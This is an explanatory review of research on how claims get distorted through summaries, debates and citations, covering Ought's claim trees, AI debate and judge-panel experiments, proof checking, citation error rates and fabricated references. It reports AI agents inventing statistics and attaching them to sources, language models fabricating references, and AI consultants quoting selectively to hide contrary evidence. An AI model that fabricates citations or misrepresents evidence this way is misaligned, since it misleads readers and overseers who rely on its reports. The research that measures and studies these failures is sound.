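In some chains, the researchers would add a false claim or remove a qualifier at a random step, then record whether anyone corrected it. About 75 of these changes in each arrangement would usually be enough to tell a 5% repair rate from a 20% one. The researchers would use the untouched chains to measure how often new errors appear. They should measure both rates separately at each depth, since later steps may be harder and a worker far from the evidence may have less reason to doubt the message.

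Finally, readers who had not seen the evidence would use each chain's answer to make a decision, such as how long to prescribe the drug. If their decisions were about as good after sixteen steps as after two, the remaining errors would matter little. If the decisions got steadily worse even when every worker could consult the evidence, access to it would not be enough to stop errors from growing.

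## Whether a judge can assess one part of an argument alone

Letting every worker consult the evidence would probably stop some errors from spreading, but it would also give up much of the expected benefit of factored cognition, because splitting the work saves little if each worker has to read the whole file. The method depends on steps that a person can judge correctly while seeing almost nothing else.

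### Film reviews, one step at a time

In 2020, Ought tested this with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a claim tree, which supports a main claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

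Some judges read the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Neither group saw the review or the rest of the tree. The full trees had about four steps on average, and seven or eight people judged a typical step. Ought rejected a claim if any step in its tree failed.

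Ought had enough judgments to analyse 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full trees, the results depended on how Ought combined the judgments of each step and how high the combined figure had to be for the step to pass. After seeing the data, Ought looked for settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. The best rule passed a step if a judgment close to the lowest it received was above 23%. This rule accepted ten true claims and one false one, so 91% of the claims it accepted were true (precision) and it accepted 42% of the true claims (recall). It classified 69% of all claims correctly.

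With a different rule, which required the median judgment to be above 75%, precision fell to 60%, recall to 25% and accuracy to 55%. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. The 91% precision is also a rough figure because it rests on 11 accepted claims. Even if Ought had fixed the rule in advance, ten correct out of 11 would be compatible with a true precision from about 59% to almost 100%.

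The best rule let one sceptical judge veto a step. This probably helped because judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including steps the experts thought were false, so averaging could hide the doubts of the few judges who noticed a problem.

But vetoes also block true claims. If true claims got through trees of about four steps 42% of the time, and each step was judged independently, each step passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a true claim with 20 steps would get through less than 2% of the time. Ought hoped that larger trees would eventually do better than small ones, which could happen only if their smaller steps were much easier to judge.

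### When the rest of the text changes the meaning

Ought also examined the mistakes under an intermediate rule, which accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. One of the false claims, in simplified form, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations said that the "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and that the film "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer was describing immature adults in their twenties, and mentioned that one was a college graduate. This was clear from the whole review, but someone who saw only the quotations had good reason to take "kids" and "brats" to mean teenagers.

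In some cases, the claim is more than 60% likely to be true given the quotation, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. The second expert could reply only with quotations of about 200 characters. Sometimes 300 characters would have provided enough context, but in other cases the relevant context was scattered through a review of about 5,000 characters.

A short reply can fail when the evidence is spread over many small clues. A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the rest of the review has to shift the odds by a factor of 13.5. If one sentence does this, the second expert can quote it. But the review might instead contain ten clues that each shift the odds by a factor of 1.3, which together are just enough. Quoting two of them would lower the probability only from 60% to 47%, and the judge would still think the claim could easily be true.

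Other mistakes had less to do with hidden context. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But no subclaim gave the politics as the reason for the excitement, which was actually about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked this gap, though they could have noticed it from the subclaims alone. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations and there was no sentence to quote. Missing evidence of this kind contributed to eight of the nine wrong acceptances.

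Some true claims failed because their evidence didn't fit into short quotations. A paragraph in one film review described a decent woman's unlucky encounters, such as a stranger in a bar spoiling the plot of her new book. The whole paragraph made the film sound good, though no single sentence did. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the twelve wrong rejections. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight, so judging steps in isolation was not the only problem.

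Ought suggested several fixes, including simplifying the steps and letting the second expert explain an objection in words. An explanation could have exposed the gap in the claim about China, and it might have summarized the clues about the activists' age. But the judge would then have to decide whether to trust the summary.

### Splitting a claim to check it

Automated fact-checkers face a similar problem when they split a long claim into smaller ones. Splitting can help because, as *CREDENCE* (2026) explains, strong support for most of a claim can outweigh a contradiction in the rest when a model judges the claim whole. Suppose a model has the trial report and must check the sentence "The drug reduced relapse among hospital patients over a year". The report supports everything except the period, which was eight weeks. The model is more likely to notice the mistake if it checks the period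 separately.

Whether splitting a claim into parts helps depends on the evidence supplied with each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved results by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 when each part had evidence chosen for it. When every part had the same evidence, selected for the original claim, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered the score by 0.07 on another. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made models worse at checking claims about numbers, mainly because some of the subquestions distracted them with side issues.

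Splitting an answer into separate claims doesn't usually damage the claims much. *VetScore* (2026) reports a hand check of 120 passages from answers about animal health, which a model had split in this way. Eleven had problems, most of them minor. Five of the eleven had their meaning changed slightly, and two were left with a word such as "it" that had nothing to refer to. So finding the right context for each claim seems to be harder than splitting the answer.

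### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing context. The judge sees more of the argument than Ought's judges did, but still much less than the debaters know. A debater who had read the film review could have answered "rich kids" by pointing out that one of them had finished college.

Early experiments found that showing judges arguments for competing answers did not make them more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people up to five minutes with a passage, a question and two possible answers. In one condition, judges also saw quotations selected to support each answer. In the other, they saw the same quotations plus an argument for each answer and then a counter-argument to each. When there was only a mild incentive to abstain if unsure,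 people answered correctly 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment with a single round of arguments had also found no improvement.

These judges could read the passage themselves, so they didn't depend on the debaters to find the evidence. Debate did help when researchers hid the text from the judges. In Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment with human experts, judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found gains from debate in 2024, using AI debaters.

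The advantage shrank when the judges could read the passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude from this earlier work, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, that some of the gains came from debaters finding evidence rather than from the judge checking better. Kenton and colleagues found a similar result in 2024 with strong AI debaters and weaker AI judges. On mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, debate had smaller advantages over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

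This limits what the successful experiments show about supervision. When a judge lacks only a text, a debater can supply the missing information by quoting it, provided the judge can trust the quotation. But even the whole text may not be enough for a judge who lacks expertise.

### An objection the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues tested debates in which no text was hidden from the judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model, the judge, read the exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, there was no critic, and the first model defended its own solution, whereas consultants in some earlier experiments had to defend an answer assigned to them.

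The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objection for itself. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges checked much less once there was a critic, treating its objection as one more opinion to report. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

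Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. This is encouraging for the idea that a judge can assess one part of an argument alone. If a critic says that a program fails on a list with one item, the judge can work through that case without understanding the rest of the program, because the objection includes the context needed to check it.

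### Debate and people's earlier beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. One asked whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and then given up. Participants chose an answer, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

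Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four did the opposite. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57% to 73%, more than in the debate experiment.

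The pattern of switching is stronger evidence for debate than the final scores are. The people who read debates started out less accurate, and the final nine-point difference between the groups could be due to chance. More than two in five people who read debates also ended with the wrong answer. In a further experiment, Carro and colleagues asked a related question after the debate instead of repeating the original one. Accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than guessing.

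Judges are swayed partly by things unrelated to the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manner of presentation moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points.

AI judges gave mixed results in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A much smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models' training data probably included most of these facts, so the debaters had little to add.

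The researchers also instructed the AI judges to hold a true or false belief about each technology. After reading a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further towards the belief it had been given. Among judges with a false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Results for the other models varied, and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its false beliefs. Some of these results may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions, because the judges were told to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change their minds if they found good reasons in the debate.

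### Panels of judges

Several people might catch a flaw that one person misses. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting the human judges into 72 groups of three, with each group made up of people who had read the same debate, and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the highest final accuracy of any arrangement with human judges, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups, and the gain from debate was the same. The judges never met, because the researchers formed the groups afterwards from answers they already had.

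In another experiment, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Seven people gave up a right answer and six gave up a wrong one. Accuracy stayed at about 62%, but average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. A reader who knew only the confidence figures would have thought the discussion had been useful.

Carro and colleagues looked more closely at minorities in panels of AI judges, again with beliefs supplied in the instructions. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion:

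| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made from one model, correct minorities gave in to the majority more often than mistaken ones, even though the correct minorities had started out more confident. This difference is uncertain with three judges, but the contrast between single-model and mixed panels is clear with seven. Requiring agreement reduced the accuracy of three-copy panels from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels in which most judges were right sometimes abandoned the right answer during discussion.

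Discussion among seven AI judges running on a mix of models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the backgrounds explains the gain. The results also don't show that people in a correct minority give way, since the researchers measured this only in AI panels. Still, it seems wise to record each judge's verdict and reasons before any discussion. On the drug panel, this would preserve the two dissenters' point about the missing patients even if the other ten later persuaded them to drop it.

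### Giving a step its context

Mathematical proofs allow a more direct test of how much context a judge needs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of presenting proofs to GPT-5.4 mini, which looked for mistakes in 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. The solutions contained 1,860 steps.

The model did worst when it was given only the problem and one step. It missed more mistakes and raised more false alarms than when it judged the same step with the whole solution in view. Judging every step with the whole solution in view took about 56 calls per solution and found as many mistakes as reading the solution through once, but with fewer false alarms.

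The best results came from rewriting each proof as self-contained blocks. Each block contains its assumptions, its conclusion and the earlier results it uses, and the model checks whether the conclusion follows. In one solution, an earlier result showed that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the non-zero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The later step overstated the earlier result, much as the guideline overstated the drug trial. The model noticed the error when both statements were in the same block.

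A reviewer who can see the original solution still needs to check each self-contained block. In the full method, another call to the model reviews all the suspected mistakes, discards false alarms and adds any mistakes the earlier checks missed. When Barkallah and colleagues removed this review and accepted every suspected mistake, the method did worse than reading the solution through. Rewriting can also accidentally fix a mistake or introduce a new one, so the researchers checked the blocks against the original, which improved the results slightly.

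Longer proofs remained difficult. In 100 mathematics papers that their authors had later corrected, the method missed about 40% of the known mistakes, even after eight attempts. The researchers tested it only on mathematics, but they expect the idea to be useful in the empirical sciences.

### Searching the whole and the parts together

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) keep the whole solution available at every step, even when checking only one part. A model first looks for mistakes in the complete solution, then splits the text into halves and then quarters, and searches each piece. The system then checks each suspected mistake separately to determine whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the result. It runs this check 16 times per suspected mistake and rejects the solution if enough of the checks confirm any one mistake.

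The aim is to spare experts from reading bad solutions without throwing away good ones. The table shows the share of invalid solutions the system rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones. The baseline is 16 votes by the same model, gpt-oss-120b, on each solution as a whole.

| Problems | Voting on the whole solution | Searching the whole and the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam mathematics competition | 38% | 70% |
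| Competition problems checked step by step by experts | 69% | 85% |
| Research problems | 36% | 58% |

Nie and colleagues chose the cut-off for rejection using the same solutions they tested, as Ought had done with its claim trees. This makes the results in both columns look better than they should, so the comparison between them is more informative than the percentages. The new method also did better when both methods used the same amount of computation. Dividing the solution into quarters gave most of the benefit, and dividing it further added little.

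A specific suspected mistake is easier to judge than a whole solution. On the research problems, the model ranked a randomly chosen invalid solution as more suspect than a valid one 68% of the time. When it judged suspected mistakes, it ranked a serious one above a harmless or imaginary one 90% of the time. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that one good objection supplies most of the value of a debate. Judging specific mistakes doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the system has nothing to check if its search never finds the flaw.

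Nie and colleagues also applied the method, using stronger models, to real research. They checked 11 mathematics papers from OpenAI and found mistakes in all of them, which experts confirmed. The main conclusions held after corrections, so a system that treated every flaw as fatal would have wrongly rejected all 11 papers. A system therefore needs to judge how serious a mistake is separately from finding it.

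### Which claims can be judged in parts

A claim can be judged reliably in parts if someone can briefly list everything that might change the verdict on each part. A proof step often meets this condition because the author can list the assumptions it uses. Many statements about data could meet it too. A judge can't safely assess "Relapse was lower on the drug" on its own, but could assess it fairly if it included the numbers in each group, the eight-week period and how many patients had dropped out. The person writing the statement would need to know that the dropouts mattered, so somebody still has to read the whole report.

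A judge assessing one part of an argument alone can most easily catch a false claim when a single fact refutes it and an opponent can point to that fact. For example, one input on which a program fails refutes the claim that the program works. The claim about the film would also have been easy to catch if a sentence in the review had stated the activists' ages.

Judging an argument in parts works poorly when the meaning depends on tone or on many weak clues, as it did in several of the reviews. It also works poorly for claims that something is missing. A judge who reads only one page of a trial report can't confirm that the researchers never followed up the patients who left, because the follow-up could be described on another page. The judge has to read the whole document or rely on someone who has.

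## Whether a citation to the source prevents distortion

Citing a source does not reliably prevent distortion, because writers get about one citation in six wrong and readers rarely correct the errors. In principle, a citation lets someone who has only one page of a trial report find the rest and see whether it supports the claim. A writer who expects this check also has a reason to be careful.

### How often the source doesn't support the claim

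In research on this problem, a quotation is any statement that a writer attributes to a source, whether or not it uses the source's own words. A quotation error is a citation whose source does not support the statement attached to it. Researchers usually measure the error rate by checking randomly chosen citations in published articles against their sources. They call an error major if the source contradicts the statement or doesn't address it, and minor if the statement gets a detail wrong. In 1985, De Lacey and colleagues found a major error in a claim that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, which cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

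*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies of this kind and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong, including 11.9% with major errors. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies and estimated that 16.9% were wrong, including 8.0% with major errors.

The apparent improvement comes from a change in how the error rate was calculated. Articles cite each reference about 1.56 times on average, but many of the studies reported only the number of references. If an article has 100 references and 156 quotations, and 25 of the quotations are wrong, the error rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. In 2015, the researchers mostly divided by the number of references. In 2025, they divided by the number of quotations, which they estimated where a study had not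 reported it. When they applied the new method to the 28 older studies, the total error rate was 17.0%, almost the same as the 2025 figure. They also found no trend in the error rate for quotations published between 1984 and 2022.

The new estimate may be slightly too low, because the error rate was 21.5% in the studies that needed no such adjustment. In the 2015 analysis, the total error rate in individual studies ranged from 6.7% to 83%. Raters usually agree well, but their agreement on minor errors was poor in the one study that reported it separately. Some researchers also count citing a review instead of the original experiment as an error, even if the claim is correct. The figure for major errors is therefore more informative than the total.

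Other fields have similar problems. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations in leading general science journals and found errors in 25%. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 20% to 30%.

*How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025) surveyed 2,648 authors, each of whom judged a real citation of their own work. They judged 16.6% of the citations to be wrong, with no significant difference between disciplines. This could be an underestimate, because authors may forgive a citation that exaggerates their findings. Still, two very different methods both give a figure near 17%, which makes the estimate more credible.

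Many of these errors affect the citing paper's argument. Baethge and Jergas mention an earlier study of psychiatric articles in which 21% of the wrong quotations were highly important to the paper's message and only 5% were negligible.

Some writers misreport a source because they are short of time or see what they hope to see in it. Others may never have opened it. Jergas and Baethge cite an estimate from physics that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other papers' reference lists. The estimate is based on tracking misprints, such as a wrong page number, as they spread from one list to the next. An author who copies a reference may still have read the paper, but copying makes it easy to cite a paper without reading it.

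### A letter of 101 words

In 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Porter and Jick. As *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* recounts, they had found four cases of addiction among 11,882 patients who had no history of addiction and received opioids during brief hospital stays. These numbers did not measure the risk of addiction for people who take opioids at home for months to treat back pain.

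In 2017, David Juurlink of the University of Toronto and his colleagues published an analysis of the 608 papers that had cited the letter by then. Of these, 439 (72%) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare. The Washington Times (2017) reported that 491 (81%) omitted that the patients were in hospital. At least 322 papers therefore did both. One paper quoted by CBS News described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction", although Porter and Jick had found four cases.

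Citations of the 1980 letter rose considerably after the opioid OxyContin went on sale in 1995. According to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, Juurlink and his colleagues believed the citations had contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' concerns about addiction. That is plausible, but a count of citations can't show how many prescriptions the citations influenced. OxyContin's manufacturer, Purdue, was also telling people that the risk of addiction was below 1%.

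The letter takes less than a minute to read, so the difficulty of checking it can't explain the errors. Its title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", probably misled some authors, because it too omits that the patients were in hospital. Anyone who copied the reference from another paper would have seen the title, the name of a leading journal and a claim that matched the title. None of this would have prompted them to check the letter, and the claim looked safer each time another paper repeated it.

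Some readers presumably did look the letter up. If one reader in a hundred checks a given citation, and a paper has 300 readers, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them checks it. But the others learn nothing unless that person publishes a correction, and few people seem to do so. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, only 11.3% of authors said they had taken action after finding an inaccurate citation of their own work.

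### References to papers that don't exist

Franz Ingelfinger, a former medical journal editor, warned that the little reference numbers in medical articles "may be no more than the trappings of credibility" and that the sources were "occasionally even imaginary" (quoted in Mogull, 2017, *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*). Imaginary sources have become much more common since researchers began using language models, which can invent a convincing title, journal and list of authors.

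Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many of these references reach the scientific literature. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review, and the rest came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in two large databases of academic papers and found matches for 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to help remove non-academic sources and repair titles that software had copied badly. This left 1.54% without a match, which they looked up on Google Scholar.

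A title that still had no match could have been invented, but it could also belong to an obscure publication or contain a copying error. The share of unmatched titles had been fairly stable before language models came into wide use, so Zhao and colleagues treated that share as the normal level of error and attributed the later increase to invented references. By August 2025, the increase was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% on SSRN, a server for social science, law and the humanities.

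That came to about 12,700 invented references in August. The widely quoted total of 146,932 for 2025 assumes that the trend continued until December. It is an estimate of how many more unmatched references there were than usual, not a count of individually identified fakes.

A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues shows the same trend but gives a much lower estimate. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that they found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. One possible reason for the gap is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a standard identification number, which a fabricated reference may lack.

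Reviewers miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes at least 53 papers with fabricated citations among the 5,290 that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025.

Looking up a title is easy but may become less reliable. Google Scholar lists works that other papers cite, even if it has no copy of them, and more and more of these entries match no real publication. A careful author who searches for an invented title might therefore find an entry and conclude that the paper exists. The audit by Zhao and colleagues has the same weakness, because they accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. A fake title that enough people had copied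 would have passed.

Removing every invented reference from journals would leave nearly all misleading citations in place, because most of them cite real papers that don't support the claim. In biomedical journals, about 0.27% of references were invented in August 2025, while about 8% of quotations contain a major error. The second figure is about 30 times the first, though they aren't strictly comparable because one counts references and the other counts quotations.

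### Quotations that a program has verified

Requiring exact quotations makes a source harder to misrepresent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes debates about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Whenever an AI debater quoted the story, a program searched the text for those words and marked the quotation as verified if it found an exact match, or unverified if it didn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

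Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% without any help. The quotations were important to these results. In a separate test with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. Khan and colleagues point out that without a way to verify quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

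The program prevents invented quotations, but it cannot check whether a quotation is representative. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. When judges asked about contrary evidence and none appeared, they couldn't tell whether it didn't exist or the consultant was hiding it.

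An exact quotation from Porter and Jick's opioid letter can mislead by leaving out a few words. A program that checks quotations against their source would accept "the development of addiction is rare in medical patients", because those words appear in the letter. But the full sentence also mentions hospitals and ends with "with no history of addiction".

In a debate, the opponent can quote the rest of the sentence. This helps only if the opponent finds the right passage. In 67% of the debates that misled human judges, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. In another 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, as with some of the film reviews Ought used. AI judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to.

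These debates were about a single story, which both debaters had in full. Khan and colleagues leave open how well the method would work for a scientific question, where the evidence is spread over many papers. An opponent might then have to show that an accurate quotation from a real paper is unrepresentative of the research, which no single quotation can do.

### Working links and unsupported statements

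AI research tools search the web and write reports with links to their sources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on this task. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the statement it was cited for only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A user who only glanced at the linked page would often miss that it didn't support the statement.

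More searching made the citations less accurate. The researchers limited how many times two of the models could use their tools, for instance to search the web, and measured how often the cited page supported the statement:

| Maximum number of tool uses | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues think that the models mix up facts when they combine many sources. The scoring may also have contributed, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no citation of its own. Some of the "unsupported" statements may therefore be ones for which the model was not citing that page, and longer reports could contain more of them.

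*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions two other tests with different figures. In one, 78% to 94% of citations supported their statements, and in the other, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The results depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as support, and newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

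*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the errors come from in three freely available systems that divide the work among several AI agents. Some agents search and summarize, others write notes, and a lead agent puts together the final report. In the best system, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation. The other two systems scored 28.5% and 7.1%. A sentence with no citation counted as a failure, so these scores don't mean that most of the statements were false.

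In the weakest system, however, 95% of the errors were inventions. Its lead agent often made up a precise statistic and attached it to a source that didn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well for overall quality as the second system's, so a reader could easily have thought them just as reliable.

In the best system, the lead agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, mostly by mishandling citations. The exact extracts that the search agents took from single documents were the most reliable material, with only 3.8% misleading without their context. When another agent combined several documents into notes, 70.8% of its sentences had a problem.

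When Hirsch and colleagues gave the lead agent the extracts instead of the notes, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a separate set of 50 questions. Telling the lead agent not to use uncited information worked equally well. The figures have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so both gains may be partly due to chance.

### Automatic citation checking

A program can check millions of titles against a database, but deciding whether a paper supports a claim takes judgment. Hirsch and colleagues used a language model for this, with six possible labels such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations". On 50 sentences that people also labeled, the model's label matched theirs 76% of the time. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored about 80% on an older benchmark that Onweller and colleagues describe.

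A checker of roughly this quality would be useful for finding errors but not for certifying that a paper has none. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong quotations and 20% of correct ones. If 169 of 1,000 quotations were wrong, it would flag about 301, of which 135 would be wrong. An editor could find four-fifths of the errors by checking only the flagged quotations, less than a third of the total. But more than half of the flags would be false alarms, and about 5% of the quotations that passed would still be wrong.

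The result also depends on whether the checker treats a missing qualifier as an error. Onweller and colleagues told theirs to accept a statement if the source supported or was consistent with it. By that standard, "addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids" could pass with a citation to the 1980 letter, because nothing in the letter contradicts it. To catch the mistake, the checker would have to ask whether the source covers everyone the statement covers, including patients who take opioids at home.

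## Which institutional safeguards reduce distortion

A citation checker can catch a missing qualifier only after someone has dropped it. Medical journals, press offices, intelligence agencies and the United Nations' climate panel have tried to prevent such omissions, usually with rules about what a short text must contain. Few of these rules have been tested. In existing tests, telling writers what to include has usually achieved little, and having an editor check the text has worked better.

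### Rules for abstracts

In January 2008, a group that sets standards for reporting clinical trials published CONSORT for Abstracts, a list of what the abstract of a randomized trial should include. In *Effect of editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (2012), Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues checked 955 abstracts that five leading medical journals published between 2006 and 2009. They focused on nine items that most abstracts had left out, such as harms and the number of patients analysed in each group.

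Two of the journals didn't mention the list to authors. The *BMJ* added it to its instructions but didn't enforce it. The *Lancet* and the *Annals of Internal Medicine* emailed authors to ask for a revised abstract, or had assistant editors make the changes. In those two journals, the average abstract gained 1.5 items almost at once. By the end of 2009 it reported 5.4 of the nine items, 53% more than the earlier trend predicted. The other three journals showed no significant change. This wasn't a randomized experiment, and the two journals that enforced the list had the resources to do so. But something else is unlikely to have improved their abstracts just then and left the other journals' unchanged.

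The list would have helped readers of the drug trial, because an abstract that gave both the number of patients who entered and the number analysed would have shown them that some had left.

Instructions alone did not measurably improve the accuracy of abstracts in a randomized trial. In *Can the accuracy of abstracts be improved by providing specific instructions?*, Pitkin and Branagan (1998) told some authors who were revising their articles about three common defects, such as figures in the abstract that didn't match the text. Of these authors' abstracts, 28% still had a defect, compared with 26% in the group that got no instructions. The final comparison included only 203 articles, so the trial rules out a large improvement but not one of up to about ten percentage points.

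The medical journal *JAMA* responded by having its editors check every abstract. Winker (1999), in *The Need for Concrete Improvement in Abstract Quality*, reports that more than half of 21 articles had a discrepancy between abstract and text before the change, and none of 27 did a year later. These were the journal's own unpublished figures, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. One criterion was that the abstract of a randomized trial should report an analysis of everyone assigned to each treatment, so that patients who leave can't distort the result. An editor applying this criterion to the drug trial would have had to ask about the missing patients.

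The rest of the evidence is limited. Cochrane's *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals* found 32 studies of editing, only three of them randomized. Abstracts and references had fewer errors when editing was more intensive. HealthDay (2025) describes a study of 496 trial reports submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. By the time the reports were published, there or elsewhere, their abstracts had improved in 0.9 areas on average. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to editors.

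Abstracts have also improved at journals that never endorsed the list. *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* found that the average score rose from 38.4% to 45.4% after 2008, and that journals scored almost the same whether or not they endorsed the list. This fits the *BMJ*'s experience, since endorsing the list doesn't commit anyone to checking. The improvement did not reach every item. In *Reporting Quality of Journal Abstracts for Surgical Randomized Controlled Trials*, only 2.4% of abstracts from 2014 to 2016 adequately described the randomization, and none gave the source of funding.

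Editors seem to find it harder to correct an overstated conclusion than to insert a missing number. A missing number is obvious, but people can disagree about whether a conclusion is too strong. DTB's *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature* summarizes a randomized trial in which editors tried to remove spin (wording that makes a result sound better than it is) from the conclusions of abstracts, with no significant effect.

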